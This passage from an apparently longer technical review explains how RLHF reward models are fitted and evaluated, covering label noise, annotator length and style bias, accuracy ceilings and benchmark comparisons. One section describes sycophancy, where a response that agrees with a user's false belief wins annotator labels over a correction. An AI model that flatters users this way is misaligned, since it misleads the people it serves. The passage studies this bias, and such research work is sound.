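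Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory on 16 artificial items with known scores, generating choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. To test the effect of margin, they spaced each item's scores evenly without changing the order, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. A small network trained on choices generated from the evenly spaced scores ordered pairs more accurately than one trained on choices from the original scores. The advantage was largest on the pairs that had been closest together, and it shrank as the number of labels grew.

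They then kept the scores fixed and varied how often high-scoring items appeared as the losers. Connectivity was low when the losers were nearly all low-scoring or nearly all high-scoring. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it could also be poor when connectivity was high. Connectivity describes the two functions that are hardest to distinguish from the data, and the true scores may not be one of them. Small margins can also keep accuracy low, even when connectivity is high. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only if the margins were already large.

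A developer can't easily apply these findings, because the margins depend on the scores that the labels are used to estimate. Connectivity is easier to estimate, but Pukdee and colleagues do so by training two networks to find the worst case, and the estimate is too high if training misses it.

### How fast do deep reward models converge?

Some rankings have enough comparisons to give every competitor its own score. In Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two language models' answers, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with reward modelling, where N responses usually have only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the best known method needs N log³ N.

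They prove that a deep network can still recover the shares if the true score is a smooth function of an embedding, a fixed list of d numbers that represents a prompt and its response. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the average KL divergence from the true shares to the predicted ones (with extreme values capped) falls with the number of labels n at least as fast as

n^(−(1 + a)s / ((1 + a)s + d))

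Here s measures how smooth the score function is, and a lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when fewer of the compared pairs have shares near 0% or 100%. The proof also requires that training get close to the lowest possible loss and that the network be regularised by limiting the size of its weights and how many are nonzero.

If s is 2, a is 1 and d is 4, the exponent is −1/2, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. But embeddings from language models often contain a thousand numbers or more. If d is 1,000, the exponent is −4/1,004, and halving the bound takes more than 10⁷⁵ times as many labels. Since reward models learn something useful from tens of thousands of labels, real preferences presumably depend on the embedding in a much simpler way than the worst case the theorem covers. The theorem shows that the method converges, but a developer can't use it to work out how many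 labels to collect.

### Learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need to predict the share of labels favoring each response. They call a model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward does. Someone who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same one with any order-consistent model. But order consistency isn't enough for RLHF with a KL penalty, where a bigger score gap leads to a bigger change in the policy.

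They also prove that a model that agrees with nearly all labels must put most pairs in the correct order, if the labels are mostly right. With both of the proof's tolerances at 5%, the model has to agree with 99.75% of labels and annotators have to be right at least 97% of the time, and even then the proof guarantees the correct order on only 75% of pairs. No model can agree with more than 60% of the labels on pairs that split people 60/40, so the guarantee is of little use where people disagree.

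Because only order matters for this purpose, Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method. They split each comparison into two examples, labelling the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 0. They train a classifier to predict the label from a single response, and use its log odds as the reward. Any standard classifier works, including ones based on decision trees.

This classifier estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it faces. If it faces every alternative equally often, this win rate is its Borda count. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C, then A wins 75% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 25%. The log odds of these win rates are 1.1, 0 and −1.1, which rank the responses correctly. But used as Bradley–Terry scores, they imply that 75% of people prefer A to B, when only 60% do. Unlike the Bradley–Terry fit, the classifier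 also doesn't adjust for the quality of the opponents, so a good answer that has only faced other good answers gets a mediocre score.

### What 12,000 runs showed

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets with three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each before and after fine-tuning. The labels came from an existing reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and were wrong more often when two responses had similar scores. The runs used 5,000 to 40,000 labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. To test each fitted model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt and measured how much this raised the true score.

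The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They also improved more consistently as labels were added, and their performance fell less as errors became more common.

This is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Yet with 40,000 noisy labels, a method that estimates something slightly different, perhaps more stably, picked better responses. Sun and colleagues used one default configuration for each method, so some of the difference could come from tuning. They also looked only at the response each model picked, so the runs don't show which method predicts shares better.

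### Which pairs should annotators compare?

The two theories seem to give conflicting advice. Pukdee and colleagues recommend large margins. Sun and colleagues conclude from their theorem that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar scores, because a small error in an extreme share causes a large error in the score gap.

Which advice is better depends on what one wants to estimate. A label is most informative about the gap between two particular responses when people are evenly split between them. For estimating the weight on a feature such as length, pairs that differ more in length are more informative, up to the point where about 92% of people agree. A pair that splits people 60/40 gives about an eleventh as much information about the weight as one at 92%, and a pair at 99% gives about half as much. Labels are therefore least useful for estimating the weight when the responses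 are nearly identical or so unequal that everyone agrees.

Two responses from the same language model are often too similar for annotators to label reliably. Sun and colleagues tried pairing responses to different prompts, which increases the average score gap. In their model of annotator error, when the scores of responses to one prompt have a variance of 1, 67.5% of labels on same-prompt pairs are correct. If the prompts' average scores also have a variance of 1, pairing across prompts raises this to 72.5%.

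In the experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. The benefit was largest when each prompt's two responses were close in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps almost as small as those of deliberately similar pairs, so comparisons within a prompt may well have the same disadvantage in ordinary preference data. Comparisons across prompts also determine the constant in each prompt's rewards that ordinary labels leave undetermined.

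The simulated annotators, however, had a score for every response on a common scale. A person asked whether a limerick is better than an explanation of a medical condition may not have a stable preference, or may just prefer one of the topics. The experiment did not measure how noisy people's answers to such questions would be.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, instead change how the responses are written. A language model usually writes each response independently. They have it write a tree, where several continuations branch off from a shared beginning and each branch then splits in the same way. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response, and annotators compare randomly chosen pairs of these responses. Because many responses share passages, a label on one pair also gives information about others.

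They calculate that, under their assumptions, this reduces uncertainty about rewards by up to a factor of order log n / log log n. Their method won an average of 65% of comparisons with the baselines across three language tasks. Their theory assumes that each label is a number measuring how much better one response is than the other, so it fits less well when annotators only choose between two responses.

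### More pairs, or more labels per pair?

A developer who can afford 50,000 labels could put one label on each of 50,000 pairs or ten on each of 5,000. More pairs are better for estimating a general tendency. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average share of people who prefer the more formal of two responses, and the true average is 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs. With one label on each of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.5 points. With ten labels on each of 100 pairs, it is 2.4 points, because the 100 pairs may be unrepresentative and repeated labels on the same pairs don't correct for that.

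*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two options for language models that act as judges. Given a prompt and two responses, a judge writes a prediction of the share of people who would prefer one of them. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions against shares estimated from ten labels per pair on 1,000 test prompts.

| Training method | Pairs × labels per pair | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
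|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning, squared-error reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues conclude that labeling many pairs once is more efficient, and attribute this to the greater variety of prompts. But the training method changed along with the data. Supervised training teaches the judge to reproduce the exact digits of the share and gives no credit for a close number, whereas the squared-error reward depends on how close the number is. With the log reward, Qwen did worse after training on 50,000 pairs than either supervised version did after training on 5,000. For both judges, the choice of reward made about as much difference as the choice of data, or more. A fairer test would use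 the same training method on both datasets.

The labels came from an AI model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so they may vary less than real annotators' labels, or in different ways. The best judge had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 28 percentage points, and noise in the ten-label estimates can explain only part of that. It still agreed with the majority on 87% of pairs.

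Repeated labels are more useful for testing a reward model than for training it. With one label per pair, a developer can't separate label noise from the model's own error, but two labels from different, randomly drawn annotators are enough. Suppose the model predicts that a share g of annotators prefer the first response, the true share is η, and the labels y₁ and y₂ are each 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The product (y₁ − g)(y₂ − g) then has an expected value of (η − g)². Its average over many pairs estimates the mean squared difference between the predicted and true shares, even though two labels give little information about the share on any one pair. A developer could therefore spend most of the budget on single labels for new pairs and set aside a few thousand pairs with two labels each for testing.

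## Can a reward model be more accurate than the people who labelled its data?

A reward model can be more accurate than everyone who labelled its data, if accuracy means picking the response that most people would prefer after judging carefully. Annotators make errors because they misread responses, click the wrong button or get tired. Having an unusual taste doesn't count as an error here. Suppose each annotator records the wrong choice on 20% of pairs, independently of everyone else. If everyone would prefer A on reflection, each annotator picks A 80% of the time, but a reward model fitted to enough of their labels picks A every time. However, if annotators tend to make the same mistake, the reward model learns it.

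### Random flips

Let p be the share of annotators who really prefer A, and let ρ be the chance that an annotator records the opposite of what they prefer. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and reports it correctly, or prefers B and slips. The observed share is therefore

q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p

If a fraction ρ = 20% of labels are flipped, a true preference share of 70% for response A appears as 62%. The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49, but A still scores higher. Flips multiply the distance between the share and one half by 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.6 here. The ranking reverses only if ρ is above one half, and at exactly one half the labels contain no information about which response is preferred.

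A flip rate of 20% may be realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged the same pairs twice changed their choice 32% of the time. People with fixed preferences and a 20% flip rate would change theirs equally often, because their two labels differ when exactly one is a slip, and the probability of that is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. However, some of the participants may have changed their minds.

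Although neural networks can memorise wrong labels, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, suitable deep networks still reach the accuracy of the optimal decision rule when some training labels are randomly flipped. With two classes, this holds for any flip rate below 50%. With ten equally confusable classes, it holds for any rate below 90%, because the correct label is still the most common one. They also trained image classifiers on ten classes and found that accuracy fell very slowly until close to that limit. When the wrong labels for each class all pointed to the same other class, the limit dropped to 50%.

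Random flips distort scores more than decisions. With ρ at 20%, a 99% preference for A appears as 79%, which shrinks the score gap by 71%, from 4.6 to 1.35. For a 70% preference, the gap shrinks by only 42%. Even if everyone prefers A, the gap can't appear larger than 1.39. A policy trained on these scores will give too little weight to large improvements relative to small ones.

Flipped labels can also make a Bradley–Terry model misspecified, even when people's real preferences fit it perfectly. Suppose the true gaps are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. After flips they appear as 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. The model requires the first two gaps to add up to the third, and they no longer do.

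### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo its effect on the share by solving the formula for p:

p = (q − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

An observed share of 62% gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 70%. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, treat the more general case where the two kinds of error have different rates. Let ρ_A be the chance that someone who prefers A records B, and ρ_B the chance that someone who prefers B records A. Then

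q = ρ_B + (1 − ρ_A − ρ_B)p

which one can solve for p as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

Because a reward model rarely has enough labels to estimate q for each pair separately, Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss instead. If both rates are 20%, the corrected loss for a label is

(0.8 × loss on the recorded label − 0.2 × loss on the opposite label) / 0.6

If an annotator really prefers A, the recorded label in this formula is A 80% of the time and B the other 20%. The terms for B cancel on average, leaving exactly the loss on A. Minimising the corrected loss on flawed labels therefore has the same target as minimising the ordinary loss on perfect ones. In a simulation, the paper's methods got more than 88% of decisions right with 40% of the labels deliberately corrupted.

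The correction requires more labels. Estimating a true share of 70% to a given precision takes about three times as many labels when 20% are flipped as when none are, and about thirty times as many when 40% are. The correction also worsens overconfidence in a flexible model with one label per pair. Ordinary log loss levels off at zero as the score gap grows, but the corrected loss falls without limit because it subtracts the loss on the opposite label. A developer who uses the correction needs to regularise the model or cap its scores.

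If only the decision matters, it is enough to move the threshold and choose A whenever q exceeds (1 − ρ_A + ρ_B)/2. This threshold equals one half only if the two error rates are the same.

All these corrections need information that a single set of anonymous labels doesn't provide. An observed share of 62% could come from a true share of 70% with 20% flips, or from a true share of 62% with no flips. Asking the same annotators again helps estimate how often they make random errors, but an annotator who always picks the longer response will look perfectly reliable.

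### Models of expert judges

Psychologists were studying models fitted to human judgements decades before reward models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings by least squares. The fitting did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, just as a reward model's training data contain no independent record of which response is better.

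Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. Models fitted to ratings of only a tenth of the patients did better than the psychologists on the remaining patients in 72% of comparisons.

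A decomposition of the correlations explains why:

model's correlation = G × Rₑ

judge's correlation = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + skill that a weighted sum cannot express

Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum. G measures how well the judge's implicit weights match the best ones, and Rₛ measures how consistently the judge applies those weights. The averages were 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.68 for G and 0.77 for Rₛ. The model's correlation with the diagnoses is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's correlation to about 0.07 below the model's. Noticing patterns that a weighted sum misses raised it by a little under 0.05, so it remained below the model's.

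Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them. The averaged ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35. A model fitted to the averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency. A reward model combines the two methods, since it pools labels from many annotators and then applies one scoring function to every response.

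Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a reason to doubt that these models extract an expert's knowledge and discard the noise. For five studies, he compared models of judges with models that used equal weights and models that used weights of random size, chosen so that each input counted in the right direction. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

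| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
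| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of judges beat the judges every time, but random weights did about as well overall, and equal weights did better than both. Most of the advantage therefore came from applying a sensible rule consistently, and little from the judges' particular weights. Dawes argues that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

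Later reviews mostly agree that models are more accurate than the judges they are fitted to. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that models were more accurate overall, with no clear difference between experts and novices. One exception was a study in which judges estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. The judges' correlations with the true scores were 0.14 to 0.19 higher than their models', although in another study of the same task the models did slightly better. *Determinants of linear judgment*, which covers more than 250 judgement tasks, found that models were more accurate on average in every category of task. Their advantage was larger when judges had less expertise or no chance to learn. Those figures come from the decomposition rather than from testing each model on new cases.

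The results are encouraging for reward models, but Goldberg's models could use only 11 inputs, all of which psychologists had designed to be relevant. A neural network that reads the whole text can pick up skills that a weighted sum would miss, but it can also pick up habits that annotators are unaware of and would not endorse.

### Errors that annotators share

Averaging cut the psychologists' inconsistency (1 − Rₛ) from 0.23 to 0.11, but it did much less to correct errors they shared, raising G only from 0.68 to 0.72. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if judges share misconceptions about which information matters, a model of them will also weight that information wrongly.

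A model fitted to experts' judgments can copy their mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), a review of such models, describes an old study in which Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

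People can make the same mistake about text. Suppose a short answer is correct and a longer one is wrong, but 30% of annotators always pick the longer answer. The other 70% read carefully, and 60% of them prefer the short one, so it wins only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the labels. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the labels scores the short answer 0.32 lower than the long one, whereas a model fitted only to the careful readers' labels would score it 0.41 higher. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the developer more confident that the long answer is better.

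The error rates here are unequal. Annotators who would prefer the short answer if they read carefully choose the long one 30% of the time, while those who would prefer the long one never make a mistake. The short answer therefore wins a majority of labels only if more than 71% of careful readers prefer it. Priebe and colleagues quote a formula showing that error rates of 30% and zero can make a classifier wrong up to 2.5 times as often as the optimal rule. That worst case occurs when careful readers split close to 71/29 on every pair and the fitted model scores the minority's choice higher each time.

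A developer who knew about the 30% could divide 42% by 0.7 and recover the true 60%. But the labels would look the same if everyone read carefully and 58% preferred the long answer.

In real data the error rate also varies from pair to pair. A bias towards long answers causes no errors when both answers have the same length or the longer one is better. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Noise*, study errors that depend on the item in this way. They divide items by whether the optimal decision is the same for flawed labels as for perfect ones. Where it is the same, ignoring the errors is close to the best that any method can guarantee, though learning takes longer if the errors have pulled the share of labels favouring the better answer towards one half.

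Where the decisions differ, no method that uses only the flawed labels can reliably find the right answer. If they differ on 10% of pairs, the best possible guarantee still allows about 5 percentage points of extra error, the same as guessing at random on exactly those pairs. Ignoring the labelling errors can add the full 10 points. Doing better requires outside information, such as a set of responses independently checked for correctness, or a reason to believe that length should not matter.

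### Length and style in trained reward models

Researchers have known about length and style biases since 2020, when they trained some of the earliest reward models for text. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of public preference datasets in which the chosen response was the longer one 56% to 63% of the time. In reward models trained on such data, this mild tendency becomes a strong correlation between length and score.

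Ordinary training can produce this amplification. If annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time and a model learns nothing else about their choices, its score depends on length alone, so it ranks the longer response higher in every pair. A model that learns more about content will rely on length less, but length is easy to detect in every response, while correctness is often hard to judge.

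The 60% is not all error either, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. Separating style from content requires pairs where the better response is known and the style is varied. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, provides such pairs for questions about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each correct and incorrect response comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response has the more elaborate style in some pairs, the incorrect one does in others, and the styles match in the rest.

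Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 74,500 preference pairs, starting from the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. When the incorrect response was more elaborate, the reward model ranked the correct response higher only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On mathematics, the figure was 21.4%.

They then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training pairs. To find the weights, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If versions that fit a training pair well also tended to do well on test pairs with misleading style, that pair got more weight. Pairs with the opposite pattern got less. About 5% of pairs ended up with negative weights, and they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these. They then retrained the reward model, and the table gives its accuracy on RM-Bench.

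| | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect response more elaborate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The reweighted model relied less on style, but it didn't become better at judging content. Its accuracy rose 14 points on pairs where style was misleading and fell 14 points on pairs where style was helpful. It also fell slightly on pairs with matching styles, where style gives no clue.

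This trade-off makes sense because length and formatting predict which response annotators chose in the training data. Removing a predictive cue lowers accuracy even when the cue is a bad reason to prefer a response. Accuracy fell most on safety questions that a model ought to answer, dropping from 96.3% to 52.2% when the correct response was the more elaborate one. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. In those pairs, the longer response tended to be better because it answered the question.

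A version of the method that set separate targets for each subject raised accuracy on misleading pairs by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7. But it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a separate test, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. Reweighting by length alone did much worse than either version.

The gains don't contradict the result that flawed labels can't reveal a shared error. The method takes its target from RM-Bench, so its information about which responses are correct comes from that test and not from the preference labels. RM-Bench is therefore not an independent check on the method, and Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings. A more convincing result is that weights computed with one model also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, so the weights seem to reflect something about the data and not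 just a quirk of one network.

Wang and colleagues' SteerRM suppresses a trained model's internal signals for formatting without changing its weights. It raised accuracy on misleading pairs by up to 13.2 points. Another group selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, using both people and machines to discard pairs with undesirable biases, and reported the most robust results so far. Both approaches require someone to decide beforehand which cues should not count.

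Agreement with the user, or sycophancy, could distort a fit in the same way. Suppose a user states a false belief, and one response corrects it while another goes along with it. Half of the annotators check the facts, and 80% of those prefer the correction. If everyone else picks the agreeable response, 40% of labels favour the correction. Hiring more annotators like these wouldn't help, but giving them time and sources to check the claim might. Developers can't simply penalise agreement as they can length, because users are often right.

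### Do people choose by comparing scores?

The errors discussed so far are departures from a simple model of choice, in which each response has some utility for the annotator, random noise is added to each utility, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the noise has a particular bell-like shape, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different curve relating score gaps to the share of choices each response wins. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap implied by a 99% share is 11.3 times the gap implied by a 60% share, compared with 9.2 times under normal noise. Which noise distribution is assumed doesn't affect which response in a pair has the higher score, and matters only for the size of large gaps.

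Assuming the wrong form for people's utilities can also be fairly harmless. In the ellipse experiment in Dawes's table, the true value of an ellipse was size × eccentricity + size × greyness + eccentricity × greyness. No weighted sum of the three can reproduce that formula. Yet weighted sums fitted to people's estimates were closer to the true values than the estimates were, because increasing any of the three always raised the value.

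A wrong assumption about what people are comparing can do more damage. Researchers who train robots from human preferences often show annotators two short clips of behaviour and assume that the annotators compare the total reward in each. Another theory is that they compare regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it could have done from its starting point, taking into account where it ended up.

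Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step it takes until it arrives. Annotators compare clips of two robots that start ten steps from their destination. One takes three steps towards it and the other takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so if annotators judge by total reward, they should split evenly between the two. But the first robot has made no mistake, while the second will now need 16 steps for the whole trip instead of ten, so its regret is 6. Annotators would presumably prefer the first.

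A developer who wrongly assumes that people add up rewards has to explain this preference with a reward for each step. Rewards of 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away would fit. So would +1 and −1, because all the clips have the same length and adding a constant to every step doesn't change the difference between their totals. The first pair leads the robot to take the shortest route. With the second pair, every route to the destination earns the same total, however much the robot paces back and forth. Assuming regret rules out the second pair, because those rewards would make pacing as good as going straight there, and stepping away would then involve no regret.

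The dispute makes no difference when annotators compare two complete responses to the same prompt, because the best possible response is the same for both, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. It would matter if annotators compared responses to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues propose. A decent answer to an easy question might be more useful than an excellent answer to a hard one, but it would also fall further short of the best possible answer. An annotator who judges by usefulness would choose the decent answer, while one who judges by regret would choose the excellent one.

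A wrong assumption about how annotators choose distorts the reward more when the rival rules predict more different choices. In the simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, correcting Luce's rule for length reversed the annotator's choices between short and long sentences. A developer who assumed the corrected rule when the annotator followed the uncorrected one would infer a strong taste for brevity that the annotator didn't have.

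## How well do reward models predict human choices and their frequencies?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of responses outside the training data, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response an annotator chose. If people disagree about the responses, an accuracy of 75% could be the best any model can do. Developers need other tests to find out whether the model correctly predicts how many people prefer each response.

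### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that on every pair in a test, 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. A model can match a new annotator's label at most 80% of the time, by always picking the majority's choice. Two randomly drawn annotators agree on only 68% of pairs, because both pick the majority's choice 64% of the time and both pick the other response 4% of the time.

If p is the share who prefer the more popular response, then

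highest possible accuracy = p

agreement between two annotators = p² + (1 − p)²

| Share preferring the more popular response | Highest possible accuracy | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the two is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is never more than 12.5 percentage points. A reward model can beat the agreement rate without measuring quality by always picking the majority's choice, whereas each annotator is sometimes in the minority. If the more popular response were always the longer one, a program that picked the response with more words would score 80%.

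Researchers often know how much annotators agree but not the shares on individual pairs. If two randomly drawn annotators agree on a fraction A of pairs, the highest possible accuracy lies somewhere between A and

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 68% of the time, the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting their choices is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if the majority is the same size on every pair, and 68% if people are unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest.

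Test designers can also raise the ceiling through their treatment of labels. If three annotators label each pair and the majority decides, a model that always picks the response 80% of people prefer will match the majority label 89.6% of the time. Discarding close calls has a similar effect. Suppose 40% of people clearly prefer A, 20% slightly prefer A, 10% clearly prefer B and 30% slightly prefer B. A then gets 60% of all labels but 80% of the clear preferences. Accuracies from tests that handle labels differently are therefore not comparable.

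MultiPref has four labels per comparison, so we can calculate a limit on reward model accuracy without assuming how the labels split. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of MultiPref's comparisons. On each of those, at least one of the four labels will differ from the model's choice, whichever response it favours. No model can therefore match more than about 89% of MultiPref's labels, and the true limit is lower if many comparisons split two against two.

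### Accuracy and agreement in the early studies

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the study behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the model's size, and likewise with each doubling of the number of labels. It was slightly higher on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, and lower when both responses were good.

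Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers, the crowdworkers and the reward model on about 320 pairs. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with the agreement in OpenAI's studies of summarisation in 2020 and instruction-following (InstructGPT) in 2022. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

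A reward model can agree with researchers more often than crowdworkers do just by siding with the majority. Suppose 80% of crowdworkers and 70% of researchers prefer response A over response B. A randomly chosen crowdworker and researcher then agree 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, while a model that always picks A agrees with the researcher 70% of the time.

The 63% is the rate of agreement between two groups that may have had different standards, though later papers, such as Wang and colleagues', sometimes cite it as the rate at which annotators agree with one another. It puts no upper limit on a reward model's accuracy. If each group had been unanimous and the two had differed on 37% of pairs, agreement would also have been 63%, yet a model could have predicted every crowdworker's label. The figure also has a margin of error of about 5 points. Bai and colleagues suspected that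 the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites the assistant and summarisation studies for the claim that people often agree less than 77% of the time on helpfulness, harmlessness and the quality of summaries. Its large reward model had accuracies of 77.7%, 77.0% and 76.4% on the three tasks. The model could still have been about 10 points short of the best possible accuracy, because an agreement rate of 77% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 77% to 87%.

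### Human choices or verified answers?

Developers mostly compare reward models on public benchmarks. Many of these don't test whether a model predicts people's choices, because their "correct" responses are ones that someone has checked or constructed.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose not to use human preferences in *RewardBench 2* because these are subjective. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and on most of them a model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". People check the mathematics, and two language models have to agree on whether a response is factually accurate. For some prompts, Malik and colleagues made the wrong responses by having a language model answer a slightly altered question.

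The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), introduced by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, has two halves. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers to their own questions, and accuracy on it excludes ties. The second uses questions whose answers a program can check, on the assumption that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

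| Benchmark | What decides which response is correct | Does it test prediction of human choices? |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | Yes |
| PPE, correctness | Answer keys, code tests and other automatic checks | No |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, people or language models, depending on the subject | No |
| RM-Bench | Known correct and incorrect responses | No |

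*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracies on PPE's human votes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million and used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table combines their results with some from Wang and colleagues, whose own model is DRM-Multi.

| Model | Human votes (PPE) | Verified answers (RewardBench 2) |
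|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, from Llama 3.1, with extra data | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, from Llama 3.1 | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, from Qwen3 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 64.2% | 76.7% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.8% | 45.5% |
| DRM-Multi, 8B | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

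The two columns often rank models differently. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 31 points higher than Starling-RM-34B at finding verified answers but 10 points lower at predicting votes, where it barely beats guessing. A high score on RewardBench 2 is weak evidence that a model can predict what people will choose. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can infer little from its result about how well current language models would do as judges.

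Most of the older models in the table predict between 60% and 68% of votes. Always picking the longer response would do nearly as well on some data, since annotators in several public datasets chose it 56% to 63% of the time. But on the correctness half of PPE, a rule that used only length was right 46% of the time.

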